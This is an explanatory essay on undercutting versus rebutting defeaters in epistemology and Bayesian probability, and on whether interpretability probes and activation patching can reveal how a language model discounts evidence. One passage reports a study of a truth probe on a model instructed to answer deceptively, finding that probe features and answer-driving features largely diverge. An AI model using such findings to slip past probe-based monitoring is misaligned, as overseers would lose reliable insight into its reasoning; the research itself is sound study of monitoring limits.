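# Can interpretability tell whether a model's evidence was undercut or outweighed?

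## Two ways for evidence to lose its force

In epistemology, a defeater is information that removes or reduces the support a piece of evidence gives to a conclusion. The two main kinds are undercutting defeaters, which break the link between the evidence and the conclusion, and rebutting defeaters, which support the opposite conclusion but leave the evidence with whatever force it had. A strong enough rebutting defeater outweighs the evidence. The philosopher John Pollock drew this distinction in work published in 1970 and 1974, and logicians, legal theorists and computer scientists have since adopted it. It also applies, at least in principle, to language models. When a model stops following a piece of evidence, it may have stopped counting the evidence, or something else may have outweighed it.

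Suppose someone wants to know whether the car that drove away from an accident was black, and starts with no view either way. A witness says it was. In one version of the story, the listener then learns that the witness had her back to the road and guessed a colour because the police officer seemed to want one. In the other version, nobody doubts her, but a second, equally reliable witness says the car was not black. The listener ends up undecided in both versions, but has no evidence about the car's colour in the first and two good pieces of conflicting evidence in the second.

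### Pollock's definitions

Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, started from the prima facie reason, which creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion without guaranteeing it. Let P be a prima facie reason for Q. A rebutting defeater is any reason for denying Q. An undercutting defeater is a reason for denying that P would not be true unless Q were true. Pollock wrote this denial as P ⊗ Q, which can be read as "P does not guarantee Q". In the story, P is "she says the car was black" and Q is "the car was black". Ordinarily she would not say the car was black unless it was. Evidence that she was guessing is an undercutting defeater, because she might then have said "black" whatever the colour. The second witness provides a rebutting defeater, since that testimony is a reason to deny Q itself and doesn't explain how the first witness came to be wrong.

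In Pollock's standard example, also about colour, an object looks red, which is a prima facie reason to think that it is red. Then the observer learns that red lights are shining on it, and that such lights can make things look red when they are not. The original reason no longer supports the conclusion, but nothing suggests that the object is some other colour. As Pollock (2001) wrote in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, "red objects look red in red light too." If a reliable friend had seen the object in daylight and called it white, that would have been a rebutter.

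Pollock's later paper *Defeasible Reasoning* gives an example involving testimony. Someone who has seen many white swans concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that they are not, which rebuts the conclusion. Simon, whom the listener trusts, then says that Herbert is incompetent. This removes the support that Herbert's word had given. It doesn't cast doubt on whether Herbert spoke, or give any reason to think that all swans are white, since an incompetent man can be right by accident. Pollock notes that rebutting, unlike undercutting, is symmetrical. Two conflicting witnesses count against each other, and if they are equally reliable, neither should be believed over the other. But if the first witness is said to have been guessing, her saying "black" is no evidence that she wasn't.

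The asymmetry affects what defeated evidence can still do. Pollock argued in 1994 that if two equally reliable friends disagree about whether it is raining, one should withhold belief. He classed both reports as under "provisional" defeat, meaning that neither justifies a belief but each can still block other conclusions. A report with an unopposed defeater suffers "outright" defeat and can block nothing. Suppose the listener in the car story later finds another reason to think that the car was not black, such as that the likely driver owns a white one. If the witness was guessing, her report does not count against this new reason. If someone else merely contradicted her, her report still does.

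De Benedetto and Peruzzi (2026), in *Higher-order evidence and legal cross-examination*, argue that cross-examination mainly aims to undercut testimony by attacking its reliability, and that bringing out contrary facts is secondary. They also supply what amounts to a test for undercutters, which is whether the evidence would weaken a report whichever way it pointed. Poor lighting at the scene is an undercutter because it would weaken a report that pointed to guilt and a report that pointed to innocence alike. A second witness who says "not black" is a rebutter, because that testimony weakens a first report of "black" but would strengthen a first report of "not black".

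In real cases, undercutting and outweighing are seldom so easy to separate. De Benedetto and Peruzzi describe the Colombian trial over the 2010 death of a student, Luis Andrés Colmenares, in which a witness testified that he had watched a group attack Colmenares. The defence produced records that placed the witness far away that night, on duty as a security guard. The records undercut his testimony but leave open whether there was an attack. The defence also pointed to conflicts between his account and camera footage and forensic reports. Such material can both undercut testimony and outweigh it, because it bears on what happened as well as on whether to believe the witness.

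Another way to attack an argument is to deny one of its premises, which is called a premise attack. For example, the officer may have misheard the witness, who never said "black". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives the example of Mark, who thinks his computer has a hardware fault because his wife tells him that an expert named Peter said so. Mark then learns that it was John who said so, and John knows little about computers. This need not conflict with Pollock's view that rebutting and undercutting are the only kinds of defeater, because a premise attack is a rebutter of the belief on which the conclusion rests.

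The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* uses "undermining" an argument to mean contradicting one of its premises, as argumentation theorists do, but the encyclopedia's *Evidence* (2006) uses "undermining" to mean undercutting. *Evidence* also leaves open how fundamental the distinction between the two defeaters is, and philosophers disagree about whether undercutting requires the reasoner to have beliefs about their own evidence.

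### Why the answer alone does not settle it

Suppose a language model is given this story in a file that contains the witness's statement and a note that she was guessing. The model correctly answers that nobody can tell what colour the car was. The statement is a cue, a piece of information that a reasoner or model treats as supporting a conclusion. At least two mechanisms could have produced the answer. The model may have stopped the statement from affecting it. Or the statement may still push towards "black" while something else pushes equally hard the other way, such as an association, learned in training, between words like "guessing" and the answer "no". The output shows only the net effect, so it would look the same in both cases. Asking the model to explain its answer is of limited help, because the explanation is also output from the same network.

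The difference shows up when circumstances change. A model that only counterbalances the cue depends on the two pushes being equal. If three people repeat the witness's guess, or the note describes the guess in unfamiliar words, the pushes may no longer balance, and the model would then answer "black" on evidence it should have ignored.

The counterweight may also have nothing to do with the note. If the file includes a second statement that the car was not black, a model could overlook the note entirely and still end up undecided. Without the second statement, it would follow the guess. This matters to anyone who tests a model before relying on it, because the test cases may contain a counterweight that later cases lack. Counterbalancing is the correct way to treat two honest witnesses who disagree, and it goes wrong only when the cue deserved no weight.

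### Looking inside a language model

If a model's output cannot show whether its evidence was undercut or outweighed, its internal state might. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what computations a trained network performs. Some of its techniques read the network's internal state, and others change that state and observe the effect on the output. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains both kinds for readers without a technical background.

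Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four. The transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each token position. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and position is called an activation. Within a layer, a component called attention brings in information from other positions. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

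In attention, a position can receive information from earlier positions but not from later ones. If the file gives the witness's statement first and the note about her guessing afterwards, the note cannot change the activations at the statement's tokens. The model can take the guess into account only at the note or after it.

Researchers usually read a model's internal state with a probe, a simple classifier trained to recover some property from activations. They could collect activations from a thousand case files, half of which describe a witness who was guessing, and train a probe to tell the halves apart. If the probe succeeds on new files, the property is decodable.

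Lincroft and colleagues illustrate activation patching, a way of intervening on a model, with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The researcher runs both, then reruns the Colosseum prompt, overwriting one activation with the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the change. If the answer doesn't change, the relevant information is elsewhere. For the witness, the researcher would copy an activation from the file in which she was guessing into an otherwise identical file in which she had a clear view, and see whether the answer changes from "black" to "undecided".

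### Information that a model has and does not use

Several experiments show that even if a probe can recover "the witness was guessing" from a model's activations, the model may not have used that information.

The clearest case is in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026). The prompts assigned a word to one key, inserted filler text, assigned a different word to another key, inserted more filler and then asked for the first word. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, often gave the wrong word. On failed trials with 256 tokens of filler, a probe on the last layer still recovered the right word 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. With 1,024 tokens of filler, restating the right assignment close to the question raised the number of correct answers from 0 out of 400 to 399.

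A probe may also rely on different features of the activations from the ones that drive the answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied a truth probe to Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They broke the activations down into thousands of component features and ranked these twice, once by how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top features on the two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Removing shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Some of the features the probe relied on therefore affected the answer, but most had little effect. This was partly because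 the ranking ignored how active each feature was. Removing features selected with activity taken into account flipped nearly three times as many answers as removing those best aligned with the probe.

The gap between reading a variable and using it to change the answer can appear early in training. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, studied six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training, at eight stages each. Even at the earliest stage, a probe could pick out the target variable almost perfectly at every size. Yet pushing along the probe's direction had no detectable effect on the answer in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage, and in four early ones it made the answer worse. A good direction for reading a variable can therefore be a poor one for changing the answer. The models may still have used the variable, since Xun pushed at only one place and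 along one direction.

Probes can also miss information that a model uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image transformer to count black shapes. In its middle layers, probes at the positions of the shapes recovered the total poorly. But when Huang and Chang copied the activation of one shape from an image with two shapes into the same position in an image with one, the model's count rose from one to two. In the final layers, probes at these positions were over 90% accurate, but copying activations there changed nothing. The experiment used one small network and artificial images, but it is enough to show that a failed probe does not prove that the information is unused.

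For the witness file, then, a probe that detects the guess shows that the information has reached the activations and leaves open whether it changed the answer. A probe that still detects "the witness said black" shows even less. A careful human listener would remember that too, because undercutting leaves the premise standing and removes only its influence on the conclusion. (After a premise attack the memory itself would need correcting.)

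Whether interpretability can tell undercut evidence from outweighed evidence thus depends on three questions. The first is whether the model registers the defeater, meaning that the note about guessing changes how it treats the statement. If it does, the second is whether the defeater cancels the cue, so that the statement stops pushing towards "black", or opposes the cue with a push of its own. The third is whether an outside observer can tell which of these happened. Showing that the model registers the defeater doesn't answer the other two questions. Patching in the activation that carries the information about guessing might well move the answer from "black" to "undecided", but it would do so whether the defeater cancels the cue or opposes it.

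## What undercutting does to probabilities

Probability theory makes the difference between cancelling a cue and opposing it precise. Both can lead to the same probability while the cue is present, but they lead to different probabilities once it is removed.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence, is simplest when written in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its negation. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. *Knowledge through social networks* uses the example of a new pregnancy test. The maker tries it on women who are pregnant and women who are not, and records how often each group tests positive. If 90% of the pregnant women and 10% of the others tested positive, a positive result would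 have a likelihood ratio of 9.

We can treat the witness to the accident like the test. Suppose she says "black" 90% of the time when a car is black and 10% of the time when it isn't. A listener who starts with a probability of 0.5 that the car was black has odds of 1. The witness's statement that it was black multiplies the odds by 9, giving odds of 9 and a probability of 0.9. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, turn this multiplication into addition. The listener starts at 0, and the statement adds ln 9, or 2.20.

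Now the listener learns that she was guessing. A guesser is equally likely to say "black" whether the car is black or white, so the statement's likelihood ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the probability goes back to 0.5. Suppose instead that a second, equally reliable witness says "not black." That statement has a likelihood ratio of 1/9 and adds −2.20, which also brings the total to 0 and the probability to 0.5.

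The results differ if the first witness never made a statement. Learning that she would only have been guessing leaves the listener's probability that the car was black at 0.5, but the second witness's statement lowers it to 0.1 because there is no opposing statement to offset it. The table gives the log-odds that the car was black, with the probability in brackets.

| | No defeater | First witness was guessing | Second witness says "not black" |
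|---|---|---|---|
| First witness says "black" | 2.20 (0.9) | 0 (0.5) | 0 (0.5) |
| First witness says nothing | 0 (0.5) | 0 (0.5) | −2.20 (0.1) |

In general, for a claim H, a cue E and a defeater D, the log-odds of H given both E and D are the sum of three terms:

log-odds(H) + ln [P(D | H) / P(D | not-H)] + ln [P(E | H, D) / P(E | not-H, D)]

The second term is what the defeater contributes by itself, and the third is what the cue contributes once the defeater is known. A pure rebutter has a negative second term and leaves the third unchanged. A pure undercutter has a second term of zero and brings the third to zero.

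Sturgeon's *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar* gives an example in which the second term is zero. A pollster asks 1,000 Texas voters how they will vote, and 87% say Republican. Then the pollster learns that the respondents chose their answers by flipping a coin. Learning this removes the reason for believing the 87% figure, but gives no reason to think that Texans will vote one way or the other.

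These definitions differ from Pollock's theory in substance. Pollock denied that two arguments for a conclusion can justify it more strongly than either does alone, but on the Bayesian account they can. Two honest witnesses who both say "black" give log-odds of 4.39, a probability of 0.988, if they are independent, meaning that what one says has no bearing on what the other says once the car's colour is fixed. On the Bayesian account, the listener must also have some idea beforehand of what a guesser would say. Evidence that one's own reasoning is faulty, which philosophers call higher-order defeat, is harder to fit into the Bayesian account, according to *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*.

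### Why undercutting needs an interaction

A reasoner who gives each piece of information a fixed weight and adds the weights up can't get the whole table right. The method works for the two opposing witnesses, with weights of 2.20 and −2.20, but not for the news of guessing. The statement alone requires a weight of 2.20 and the news alone requires a weight of 0, so the two together would come to 2.20, when the right answer is 0. The reasoner needs a further term of −2.20 that applies only when both are present. Statisticians call such a term an interaction.

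The interaction is the log-odds with both cue and defeater, minus the log-odds with each alone, plus the log-odds with neither. This is 0 − 2.20 − 0 + 0 = −2.20 for the guess and 0 − 2.20 + 2.20 + 0 = 0 for the second witness. A regression on a language model's answers can estimate the same quantity.

An undercutter removes whatever the cue had contributed, while an independent rebutter subtracts a fixed amount. If three honest, independent witnesses say "black", the listener's log-odds for black rise to 6.59. News that all three were guessing removes the full 6.59, while one contrary witness removes 2.20 and leaves the probability of black at 0.988.

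A language model that offsets one guessed statement with a fixed push of −2.20 therefore fails when there are three. It also fails when there are none, because it then answers "not black" based on news that supports neither answer. But a model that produces a counter-push only when a statement is present, and matches it to the statement's strength, would get every case right. So an interaction in the answers establishes what a model computes, but not how it computes it.

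The calculation must use log-odds, because ordinary rebuttal is not additive in probabilities. The contrary witness lowers the probability by 0.4 if one honest witness has said "black", but by only about 0.01 if three have. Anyone who measured the effect in probabilities could mistake this difference for undercutting.

The same issue arises in the psychology of persuasion. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) contrast the Bayesian view with a leading theory, the Elaboration Likelihood Model, which suggests that a message's source and content are additive cues when people think the message through. On the Bayesian view the two interact, and Collins and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people's judgements showed an interaction. They attribute this to the multiplication in Bayes' rule, but multiplication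 becomes addition in log-odds, so it would not produce an interaction there by itself. The interaction that matters here arises because a source's reliability changes the likelihood ratio of what it says. An interaction in people's ratings is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, unless the ratings can be converted to log-odds.

### When a ratio of 1 is not undercutting

A cue can stop making any difference without being discredited. In an example from *Defeaters and Disqualifiers* (Muñoz 2018), Alice reports that Bob, who is reliable, has written to her that a claim is true. She then shows her listener the letter. Her report now adds no evidence for the claim, so its likelihood ratio given the letter is 1, even though the letter confirms what she said.

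In probability theory, the letter screens off Alice's report, meaning that the report supports the claim by itself but makes no difference to anyone who has the letter. An undercutter can also screen off a cue, and so can a decisive rebutter. If a guru who is certain to be right says that a wall is not red, how the wall looks no longer matters. The second term of the formula separates these cases because it is positive for Bob's letter, negative for the guru's denial and zero for an undercutter. Identifying undercutting therefore requires checking both whether the cue has lost its effect and how the defeater alone changes the probability of the claim.

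Muñoz also argues that probabilities cannot capture everything about how evidence supports a belief. In one example, two thermometers are always accurate. The first tracks the weather, and the second tracks the first. Someone who sees only the second, reading 100°, is certain that it is 100° outside. Seeing the first as well changes none of the relevant probabilities, but the person no longer needs the second reading. The example depends on complete certainty, since with fallible thermometers, seeing the first as well would normally raise the probability that it is 100° outside. Still, it shows that two reasoners can assign the same probabilities and base their belief on different evidence.

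### Partial, mixed and reversed defeat

Discrediting information is often less conclusive than "she was guessing". Suppose the witness guesses half the time, and says "black" in half of her guesses. If the car was black, the probability that she says so is the average of 0.9 and 0.5, which is 0.7. If it wasn't, the probability is the average of 0.1 and 0.5, which is 0.3. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 7/3, and the listener ends up with a probability of 0.7 that the car was black. Halving the log-odds would give 0.75, which is wrong because we have to average the probabilities.

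For strong evidence the difference is much larger. If a witness with a ratio of 999 turns out to guess one time in ten, the ratio falls to about 19. Even an otherwise perfect witness who guessed that often would have a ratio of only 19, so a small chance of guessing greatly limits how strong testimony can be.

If the witness guesses only some of the time, the ratio also depends on what she tends to say when she guesses. If her guess is always "black", perhaps because the officer hinted at it, the ratio is about 1.7 and the probability is 0.63. If only one in ten of her guesses is "black", the ratio is 5 and the probability is 0.83, because a guess would rarely have produced that statement. If she guesses every time, the ratio is 1 whatever she tends to say.

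Pollock came to accept something similar in his 2001 paper, arguing that a defeater too weak to defeat an inference outright can still reduce the strength of its conclusion. The Bayesian account needs no separate principle for this, since a likelihood ratio can take any value between 9 and 1.

*Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares two Bayesian models of testimony. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random, and the listener is unsure which. If the listener thinks there is an 80% chance that the witness is perfectly reliable and a 20% chance that she is guessing and says "black" half the time, the listener should give her statement a likelihood ratio of 9, as in the original story.

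In this model a report also changes the listener's trust in the source. Suppose only one car in ten is black. The witness's "black" then raises the probability that the car is black from 0.1 to 0.5, but lowers the probability that she is reliable from 0.8 to 0.44. A surprising cue is therefore evidence that its source is unreliable, which undercuts the cue. Collins and colleagues found that people also revise their trust in a source according to how expected its claim is. One of the unexpected claims they used was that Valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough. The same reasoning applies to Sturgeon's pollster. A thousand fair coins would almost never give 87% for one party, so the result is a reason to doubt the story about the coins.

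Some defeaters both undercut and rebut. If somebody paid the first witness to say "black", she would have said it whatever the colour, so her statement has a ratio of 1. But people have more reason to buy testimony when the truth is against them. If such a payment is three times as likely when the car was not black, the payment itself has a ratio of 1/3, and the listener's probability that the car was black falls from 0.9 to 0.25. It would also be 0.25 if the witness had taken the money and then said nothing. In log-odds, the payment alone contributes −1.10, which is the rebuttal, and the interaction between the payment and the statement is still −2.20, which is the undercutting.

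Merdes and colleagues compare models that assume a source's reliability is independent of the claim at issue, which excludes such cases. They defend this assumption as plausible for most claims but give an exception, the hypothesis that people suffer from confirmation bias. If that hypothesis is true, anyone who reports on it is less likely to be reliable.

A source can also be worse than chance. If a witness says "black" of 10% of black cars and 90% of others, her "black" has a likelihood ratio of 1/9 and should lower the listener's probability that the car is black from 0.5 to 0.1. Merdes and colleagues mention a measuring instrument whose scale ends have been swapped, so that it reads "hot" when it is cold. Learning of the swap is not evidence about the temperature until there is a reading, just as learning that a witness is guessing is not evidence about the car until there is a statement.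 But the swap changes the cue's effect by twice as much as guessing does. The interaction is −4.39, which cancels the original 2.20 and makes the cue equally strong evidence for the opposite conclusion.

Bovens and Hartmann's basic model cannot represent such a source, because the least reliable source it allows answers at random. The other model, by the philosopher Erik Olsson, covers every degree of reliability from always wrong to always right. The listener spreads belief over these degrees, and the likelihood ratio of a report is M / (1 − M), where M is the average reliability the listener expects. An M of 0.9 gives a ratio of 9, 0.5 gives 1 and 0.1 gives 1/9. The drawback is that a listener who starts out distrustful will treat honest reports as evidence for the opposite. Merdes and colleagues consider it a problem that prior beliefs can determine whether a report supports a claim or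 counts against it.

### Explaining away

In Pollock's example of the red light, the defeater is another possible cause of the cue, since the light would make an object look red whatever its colour. This is a case of explaining away, in which learning about one cause of an observed effect lowers the probability of another. *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes* (Druzdzel and Henrion, 2013) illustrates this with an extremely good crop. Fertilizer and weather are independent, but someone who knows that the crop was extremely good, and then learns that the weather was good too, has less reason to think that the farmer used an efficient fertilizer.

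The red light example can be given the same probabilities as the witness example. Suppose a cloth is as likely to be red as not, a red light is on one time in nine regardless of the cloth's color, and the cloth looks red if it is red or the light is on. A red cloth always looks red, and a cloth of another color looks red one time in nine, so looking red has a likelihood ratio of 9 and the probability that the cloth is red is 0.9. If the light turns out to be on, the ratio becomes 1, because any cloth would look red, and the probability returns to 0.5.

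Henrion and Druzdzel (2013), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, worked out exactly when this pattern occurs. Let a and b be independent influences on an effect c, and suppose that c has happened. Learning b lowers the probability of a, or leaves it unchanged, if and only if

P(c | a, b) × P(c | not-a, not-b) ≤ P(c | a, not-b) × P(c | not-a, b)

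Rearranged, the condition is that the likelihood ratio of c for a is no higher when b is true than when b is false. If the ratio is strictly lower when b is true but still at least 1, b is a partial or complete undercutter, and b alone does not change the probability of a. So explaining away and undercutting are largely the same mathematically.

In Henrion and Druzdzel's main example, explaining away undercuts the evidence almost completely. Harry sneezes in a stranger's house. He may be getting a cold or having an allergic reaction to a cat, and either would very probably make him sneeze. In their model, a cold has a prior probability of 0.08, which the sneeze raises to 0.52. If Harry knew that he was having an allergic reaction, the model's numbers imply that the probability would fall to 0.087. This is still slightly above the prior because someone with both conditions is slightly more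 likely to sneeze than someone with only the allergy.

Harry's only evidence of a cat is indirect. He sees small paw prints on the furniture, which lower the probability of a cold to 0.27. Then he hears a small dog barking next door. The dog accounts for the paw prints, so the cat becomes less likely and the probability of a cold recovers to 0.44. This is a partial case of reinstatement, in which a conclusion returns because its defeater is itself defeated. Henrion and Druzdzel gave people this puzzle, and most got the direction of each change right.

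Confirming one cause of an observation does not always make another cause less likely. If smoke is more likely when flammable material and an ignition source are both present, then after seeing smoke, finding the material makes an ignition source more likely. An unobserved third cause can also produce this effect. Druzdzel and Henrion constructed an example in which each of two causes explains the other away whether a third is known to be present or known to be absent. When the third is unobserved and has an even chance of being present, each of the two makes the other more likely.

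Undercutting does not always involve a rival cause, even where the mathematical condition holds. The witness's guessing may explain why she named a colour, but not why she said "black". If the car was black, guessing made her less likely to say so than honest reporting would have.

Undercutting can also occur when the cue is a cause of the conclusion rather than an effect of it. Striking a match is a reason to expect a flame, and learning that the match is wet undercuts that reason, even though the wetness does nothing to explain the striking. Learning that the match is wet lowers the probability of a flame if the listener doesn't know whether it was struck, but makes no difference if the listener knows it wasn't. A test that left the striking unmentioned, instead of ruling it out, would therefore make the undercutter look partly like a rebutter.

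In the examples of the match, the cloth and the witness, a dependence holds in one context and vanishes in another. The flame depends on the striking if the match is dry, and the witness's statement depends on the car's colour if the witness was looking. *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks* (2013) formalises such relations. The usual diagrams of probabilistic dependence cannot show them, because a missing link in such a diagram means independence in every context. To undercut a cue completely, a reasoner has to represent the link between cue and conclusion as one that other information can switch off.

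## Does undercutting require beliefs about one's own evidence?

Philosophers disagree about what a reasoner must represent before its evidence can be undercut. Some think it must have a view about what its belief is based on, while others think it only needs to see that the cue no longer supports the conclusion. A related dispute in probability theory, about what a reasoner should store when it learns from experience, leads to a more definite answer.

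### Sturgeon's argument

Pollock holds that undercutters work in much the same way as rebutters, since both are reasons to believe something. An undercutter is a reason to believe that the cue does not guarantee the conclusion. Sturgeon argues that undercutters are different in kind, because they defeat a belief only in combination with a further belief about the first belief's source.

Sturgeon's argument begins with a worker who sorts items on a conveyor belt into two varieties. She thinks she tells them apart by sight, but she does it by smell. Someone she trusts tells her that her nose is blocked and that she is prone to random hallucinations of smell. She now has a reason to deny that an item would not smell as it does unless it were of the first variety, which is all that Pollock's definition requires. But Sturgeon argues that she can rationally keep trusting her judgement, since as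 far as she knows she doesn't use smell to make it. If so, Pollock's condition is not sufficient for undercutting.

Sturgeon also argues that it isn't necessary. Someone might assume, before she opens her eyes, that the way things are isn't what makes them look as they do. Something then looks red to her, and she concludes that it is red. Given her assumption, she shouldn't conclude this, even though she has no reason for the assumption.

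The positive part of the argument uses an unpublished thought experiment by the philosopher Dorothy Edgington. A burglar wants to break into a house without getting caught. He has no idea whether it has an alarm, so he plans to look first, and he is almost certain to notice an alarm if there is one. Before looking, he thinks he will probably break in if there is no alarm and probably won't if there is. Then he looks, and it seems to him that there is an alarm. From then on, his probability of breaking in is the same whether or not there really is one. The philosopher David Lewis, replying to Edgington, wrote that the alarm's influence is "over and done with". Even if the house has no alarm, the burglar will stay away because he seemed to see one.

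Sturgeon infers that the burglar has learned that the house probably has an alarm and has also registered that this opinion came from looking. According to Sturgeon, people register where their opinions come from so routinely that philosophers have largely overlooked it, and undercutting depends on it. On his view, coming to distrust a source about some claim undercuts a belief in that claim if and only if the believer takes the belief to be linked to that source. The sorter doesn't link her judgement to her nose, so the news about her nose doesn't undercut it.

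The burglar example seems to support a weaker conclusion. The burglar could get his probabilities right just by remembering that the house looked as if it had an alarm, and that he decides by how houses look. He has to remember that cue, but he doesn't obviously need a separate belief that his opinion about the alarm came from it.

### Replies to Sturgeon

McGrath (2021), in *Undercutting Defeat*, reports Juan Comesaña's objection that Sturgeon's condition does not depend on what a belief is actually based on. If the sorter heard that her eyes were unreliable, the condition would count this as undercutting her judgement, even though her eyes had played no part in it. McGrath classes this case as higher-order defeat, a third kind alongside rebutting and undercutting.

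McGrath agrees with Sturgeon about cases like the sorter's, in which a belief comes straight from experience, but not about inference. Sturgeon's pollster infers a forecast from the premise that the respondents gave certain answers. The news that they flipped coins is a reason to doubt that the premise supports the forecast, which is enough to make the inference improper. The pollster needs no belief about where the forecast came from. Falsely believing that it rests on other evidence wouldn't make the inference proper, because the forecast still rests on the poll. News about the sorter's nose would likewise be a reason not to infer an item's variety from the premise that it smells a certain way, but she isn't making that inference.

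Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejects Sturgeon's view that the two kinds of defeat work in fundamentally different ways. According to McGrath, Casullo asks whether a reasoner faced with two equally strong, conflicting sources must believe that they are equally strong before either can defeat the other. If not, Casullo sees no reason to require such a belief for undercutting. Melis (2014), in *Understanding Undermining Defeat*, is closer to Sturgeon and argues that undercutters lead people to reflect on how they formed a belief, which contrary evidence need not do.

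Tiozzo (2024), in *Dualism about undercutting defeat*, argues that the answer depends on what the undercutter defeats. The paper separates substantive undercutters, which make a belief the wrong response to the person's reasons, from structural ones, which make it incoherent with the person's other attitudes. A pollster who sticks to the forecast seems to respond wrongly to the reasons, whatever the pollster thinks the forecast rests on. The woman who assumes that looks are no guide to colour, and then trusts them, is incoherent. *A defense of doxastic defeaters* uses the same division to argue that even an unjustified belief can be a defeater, which would cover her assumption.

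If undercutting always required beliefs about beliefs, a creature without the concept of belief could not respond to it. Hofmann, in *Rational belief, reflection, and undercutting defeat*, thinks that in principle it could, since a bare disposition to stop relying on a cue when a red light comes on might be enough. Acquiring that disposition is harder, because a small child whose parent says to ignore a thermometer when the light is on may conclude that the temperature is then not what the thermometer shows. Hofmann calls this treating the light as a rebutter. In terms of likelihood ratios, the reading becomes evidence against the temperature it shows. Hofmann doubts that trial and error would teach the child the difference. It could in principle, because an unreliable thermometer is still right some of the time, but the child would have to compare readings with real temperatures while the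 light was on. A neural network that learns from examples could make the same mistake if its examples don't include such comparisons.

### A reasoner that has forgotten its evidence

Suppose a man heard the witness say the car was black, came to believe it with probability 0.9, and has since forgotten where he got the idea. A year later he reads that the witness was guessing. Under Sturgeon's condition, the news does not undercut his belief, because he no longer links the belief to the witness. McGrath's account of inference doesn't obviously apply either, since the man has forgotten the premise and has no inference left to criticise. On Tiozzo's division, his attitudes cohere, so he has no structural fault. He might have a substantive one, depending on whether the support for a remembered belief still comes from evidence the believer has forgotten.

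Whether or not the man is rational, he cannot tell that the news matters to his belief. If he remembered her words, he could reassess them as evidence. Even if he remembered only that he got the idea from a witness at the scene, news that every witness there was guessing would give him a reason to doubt it.

### Weisberg's problem

The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg raised a problem about undercutting for a standard rule of probabilistic learning. Experience often changes a probability without making anything certain, as when someone glimpses a cloth in poor light. Jeffrey conditionalization, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is a rule for such cases. It starts from a partition, a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. The experience sets new probabilities for these possibilities, and the rule works out the rest. If the possibilities are that the cloth is red (R) and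 that it is not, the new probability of any claim A is

P_new(A) = P_old(A | R) × P_new(R) + P_old(A | not-R) × P_new(not-R)

The rule is rigid, meaning that the probabilities of A given R and of A given not-R don't change. Let L be the claim that a red light is shining on the cloth. As in the earlier example, R starts with probability 0.5 and L with probability 1/9, and the two are independent. A glance at the cloth then raises the probability of R to 0.9.

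- Because R and L start out independent, P_old(L | R) = P_old(L | not-R) = 1/9.
- Because the rule is rigid, P_new(L | R) = P_new(L | not-R) = 1/9, and so P_new(L) = 1/9.
- By Bayes' rule, P_new(R | L) = P_new(L | R) × P_new(R) / P_new(L) = (1/9 × 0.9) / (1/9) = 0.9.

Learning that the light is on therefore leaves the probability of red at 0.9, when it should fall back to 0.5. Edgington's burglar example raises the same problem. Looking at the house changes the burglar's probability of breaking in, conditional on the house having an alarm, but a rigid update on "alarm" and "no alarm" would keep that conditional probability fixed.

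The reasoner could avoid the problem by updating on the claim that the cloth looks red. The table compares the results.

| | Updating on the colour alone | Updating on "it looks red" |
|---|---|---|
| Red cloth, light on | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Red cloth, light off | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Other colour, light on | 0.011 | 0.100 |
| Other colour, light off | 0.089 | 0 |
| Probability of red | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability of red after learning that the light is on | 0.9 | 0.5 |

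Both reasoners are 90% confident that the cloth is red, and they differ only in how they spread the other 10%. The one who updated on the look of the cloth puts all of it on the cloth being another colour under red light, because nothing else in the example could make such a cloth look red.

Gallow argues in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism* that having people always update on how things look only moves the problem to beliefs about appearances. Someone might discover that a drug had made her an unreliable judge of how things look to her, and that would undercut her belief about how they look.

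### Which assumption to give up

Weisberg's problem depends on four assumptions: colour and lighting start out independent, the glance directly changes only the belief about colour, Jeffrey's rule governs the update, and later news about the light should lower the probability of red. These cannot all be true, and Weisberg blames Jeffrey's rule.

Gallow agrees that the existing rules fall short, and traces this to the idea that an experience provides the same evidence whatever the background facts. In Gallow's example, Sabeen sees a cube that looks red. If the lighting is normal, her evidence is that the cube is red. If it is trick lighting, which can make anything look any colour, she has no evidence about the cube. Gallow proposes a rule that takes such conditional evidence as input. If Sabeen is 90% confident that the lighting is normal and starts out evenly divided between red and green,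 the simplest version of the rule raises her probability for red to 0.95, and returns it to 0.5 if she learns that the lighting is trick lighting.

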